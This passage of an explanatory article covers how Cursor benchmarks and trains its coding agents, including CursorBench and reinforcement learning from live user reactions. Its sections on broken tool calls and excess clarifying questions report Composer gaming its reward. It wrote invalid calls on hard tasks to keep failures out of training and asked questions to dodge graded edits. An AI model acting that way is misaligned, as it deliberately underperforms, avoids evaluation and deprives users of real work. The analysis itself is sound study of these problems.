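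This approach finds only problems that someone thinks to look for, and each new reward can create another problem. For example, a penalty on comments could teach the agent to leave out useful ones. Cursor reduces this risk by evaluating code quality and comment quality separately.

### What CursorBench measures

Cursor checks the result with CursorBench, the internal benchmark that contains the "fix" task. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the Cursor Blame tool traces code in a repository back to the request that led an agent to write it. This gives Cursor a real request paired with the committed solution. The requests come from Cursor's engineering team, and many involve its private code, which other models are unlikely to have seen in training.

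The requests are short, but the median reference solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. A vague request allows many good solutions, so Cursor uses AI agents to grade the attempts.

Cursor uses separate tests for behavior that a correctness score would miss. One measures how the agent interprets an ambiguous request, and another measures how it handles an interruption or new feedback halfway through a task. For example, a developer might stop the overnight agent to say that the library must keep accepting 30 February from one old customer. A good agent would change that part and keep the rest of its work. For each behavior, Cursor selects situations likely to bring it out and writes criteria for grading the response.

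CursorBench is closer to Cursor's product than public benchmarks are, but Cursor's way of selecting tasks misses some requests. Cursor finds requests by starting from committed code, so the benchmark probably underrepresents those the agent handled too badly to produce any usable code. The requests also come from Cursor's own engineers, who may phrase things differently from customers.

The choice of tasks can change a model's score considerably. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on version 3 of Cursor's benchmark, which consisted of edits, restructuring and bug fixes. For version 3.1, Cursor added tasks on understanding a codebase, finding bugs, planning and reviewing code, and improved some of the grading. Composer 2's score fell to 52.2%, while the score of Kimi K2.5, the model it was built from, fell less, from 36.0% to 31.9%. Composer 2's training may have helped more with editing than with the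 new tasks, although the grading changes could also explain some of the difference.

Costs on version 3.1 show why a higher score isn't always the better product choice:

| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Claude Fable 5, maximum effort | 72.9% | $18.02 |

The more expensive model costs $17.47 more and, if we treat the scores as success rates, succeeds 9.7 percentage points more often. It is worth the extra price only if a failure costs the user more than about $180. That could easily be true of an overnight task, but a failed quick edit costs far less.

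These comparisons go out of date quickly because Cursor replaces the tasks every few months. LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) lists a best score of 60.4 on version 4.0 in mid-November and already describes that version as superseded. Epoch AI also publishes CursorBench scores but takes them from Cursor's leaderboard. Outsiders can't check the private tasks or their grading, as with FrontierCode.

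### Tuning by in-house use

Companies that make coding agents employ developers who can try a model on real work before customers see it. Teo and colleagues relied heavily on this internal testing for SWE-1.5 because it let them tune the experience of using the agent in ways that general reward functions couldn't. They also released test versions under another name, "Falcon Alpha", and monitored their performance.

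Colleagues can explain what an agent got wrong, which is information a score doesn't contain. While Cognition and Applied Compute were developing the bug finder SWE-check, colleagues complained that it kept reporting bugs that weren't there. The agent would have seen its mistake if it had looked up a variable's definition, but Feng et al. realized that it had no efficient tool for doing so. They built tools for finding definitions and references, added them to both the product and the training environment, and retrained the model. A larger penalty for false alarms might have taught the agent to report fewer bugs, including real ones.

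In-house users are also still around when a patch fails a month later. But they are few and unusually skilled with agents, and they share one company's codebase and habits. An agent tuned to their preferences might ask too few questions for a beginner or explain too little to someone who doesn't know the code.

### Training on live users

Cursor can learn from far more people by using its customers' reactions as a reward. It first did this with Tab, which suggests the next edit while a developer types. Cursor reported in September 2025 that a new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and fewer unwanted ones. Tab is well suited to this kind of training because the user sees a small suggestion and accepts or ignores it at once.

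Cursor then applied the method to its Composer agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a simulated training environment can reproduce the user's computer quite well but not the user's behavior. Training on real sessions avoids guessing how people would respond.

Cursor records how users interact with the current version of its model, including whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied reply. It collects billions of tokens from these sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs the new version on its benchmarks, including CursorBench, and releases it if scores haven't dropped significantly. The cycle takes about five hours. The short cycle helps because the algorithm works best on attempts by the version it is about to update, and training on older attempts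 makes it easier to reinforce a behavior too much.

ZenML's *Engineering and optimizing an agent harness for production AI coding assistants* (2026), a summary of another Cursor article, describes similar measures for evaluating the software around the model. One of them, "Keep Rate", measures how much of the agent's code users keep. Cursor also uses a language model to judge how satisfied users seem.

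Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but they don't clearly show that the code got better. People may complain less because they wait less. An agent can also attempt only easy edits, which raises the share that persist. Jackson and colleagues don't give the original rates, the margins of error or how long an edit had to survive, so it's hard to judge the size of the gains.

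Also unlike in ordinary training, there is usually no group of attempts at the same task to average, because a user normally sees only one attempt at a request. A hard request or an irritable user can then lower the reward whatever the agent does. These influences mostly average out over many sessions, which helps explain why Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see progress. But they also give the agent a reason to avoid being graded on requests that are likely to go badly.

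### Broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Cursor's model Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded sessions with invalid calls from its training data, so Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those sessions out of the data.

Suppose an edit gets a reward of +1 if the user is satisfied and −1 otherwise, and the agent has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the edit gives an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call has no effect on training, which is equivalent to a reward of 0, so the agent does better by making a broken call whenever its chance of success is below 50%.

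A model can come to make more broken calls on hard requests without working out that they avoid a penalty. Most honest attempts at these requests fail, so training makes them less likely. Training doesn't penalize broken calls, so their share grows. On easy requests, honest attempts usually succeed, so training makes them more likely and the share of broken calls shrinks.

Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. If a success earns +1 and a failure or broken call earns −1, an attempt with a 20% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.6, which is better than the −1 for a broken call.

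### Too many clarifying questions

The second failure was harder to spot because clarifying questions are often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and the model learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward kept this incentive from reversing, and that Composer would have edited far less often if they hadn't intervened.

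They don't describe the quirk, but a simple reward with the same effect would subtract 1 for a bad edit and give 0 for a good edit or a question. An edit with a 95% chance of success would then earn −0.05 on average, so the agent would score better by asking. This would remain true as the agent improved, unless an edit was certain to succeed.

Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized. It hasn't published the new formula. One possible fix is to give +1 for a good edit and −1 for a bad one, including edits made after a question, and subtract a penalty for asking. If an answer raises the chance of success to 90% and the penalty is 0.3, the expected reward for asking is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.5. Proceeding immediately has a higher expected reward only if the agent is more than 75% sure of success. With a penalty of 0.6, that threshold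 drops to 60%.

How much to penalize an agent for asking a question is a product choice. Cursor could set the penalty low when a developer is at the keyboard and can answer in seconds, and high when a question would stop an overnight run. Keeping the total number of edits steady is a cruder fix, because an agent could meet that target while asking about the wrong requests.

Both failures happened because avoiding a graded edit scored better than trying and failing. Anyone who trains a model on live sessions has to decide what score to give refusals, questions, crashes and abandoned tasks, since leaving them out of the data also creates an incentive.

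### Are users the truest judges?

The best argument for training on user feedback is that users know what they wanted. A developer who throws away an edit has usually found it unhelpful, whereas a test can require a name that the issue never mentioned, and a maintainer's rubric can reflect tastes the developer doesn't share. Jain says that live experiments catch versions that score well with a grader but feel worse to developers. Jackson and colleagues add that real users are harder to fool than a simulated environment, so each exploit reveals a problem to fix. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model.

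That condition is the weak point, because the algorithm gets only indirect signs of what users want, such as an edit that stays or a reply that sounds annoyed. Both of Composer's failures arose in how Cursor converted those reactions into rewards. Users may well have disliked the broken calls and needless questions, but neither lowered the model's reward until Cursor changed the rules. Meanwhile, customers had to work with an agent that was learning to avoid their harder requests.

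Users also notice speed and tone sooner than hidden defects. Suppose the person who reported the date bug receives Patch C, which recognizes only the two dates in the issue. The reporter tries both dates, gets the expected error each time and thanks the agent. The reporter would also thank the agent for Patch A, though it might take a few seconds longer to arrive. In this case, the user's feedback is no better than the weak hidden test at distinguishing the two patches.

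Developers may also keep an edit without reading it, as probably happened with many hastily merged performance fixes in Qi and colleagues' study. Treating such edits as successes rewards the agent for code that looks finished. Developers may discard a good edit because the plan changed.

The consequences of an edit can take months to appear, while most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour. With a new version every five hours, the model would be 432 versions newer after 90 days than the one that wrote the code, so a bug discovered then is of little direct use for updating it. The bug could still help Cursor check its faster signals. Cursor Blame already connects committed code to the original request, so Cursor could find out whether edits that pleased users in the first hour needed more repairs later. If they did, Cursor could lower the reward for the habits those edits shared.

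Benchmarks provide some protection in the meantime, but they can miss small losses. If each version were 0.1 points worse than the last, comparing consecutive versions would not reveal the drop, yet after a week of five-hour cycles the loss would exceed 3 points. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would make the decline easier to see.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as tasks get longer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of one edit. That seems right for a feature the user can try out, but it is less convincing for code quality, since a change that took all night is likely to be long and people are less likely to read all of it.

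A developer who uses an agent at work may also not have the right to let a vendor train on the employer's code, and companies often object strongly. Excluding the original files from training doesn't remove everything confidential, because the agent's own messages can contain private function names or whole passages from the codebase. Asking for explicit consent respects these objections but changes which users do the grading. If companies with strict security and review rules decline more often, the reward will come mainly from users who check the code less.

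Jackson and colleagues are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Training on one company's sessions could teach an agent conventions that nobody there has written down, and the company could decide whether its code may be used. The sessions would also contain the company's bad habits, and a smaller group of users would provide fewer reactions to average. *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026) reported the completion of the $60 billion purchase in August, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in November that the product had become Grok Build. A customer that agreed to share its sessions with Cursor would have reason to check who now holds them and which models they may be used to train.
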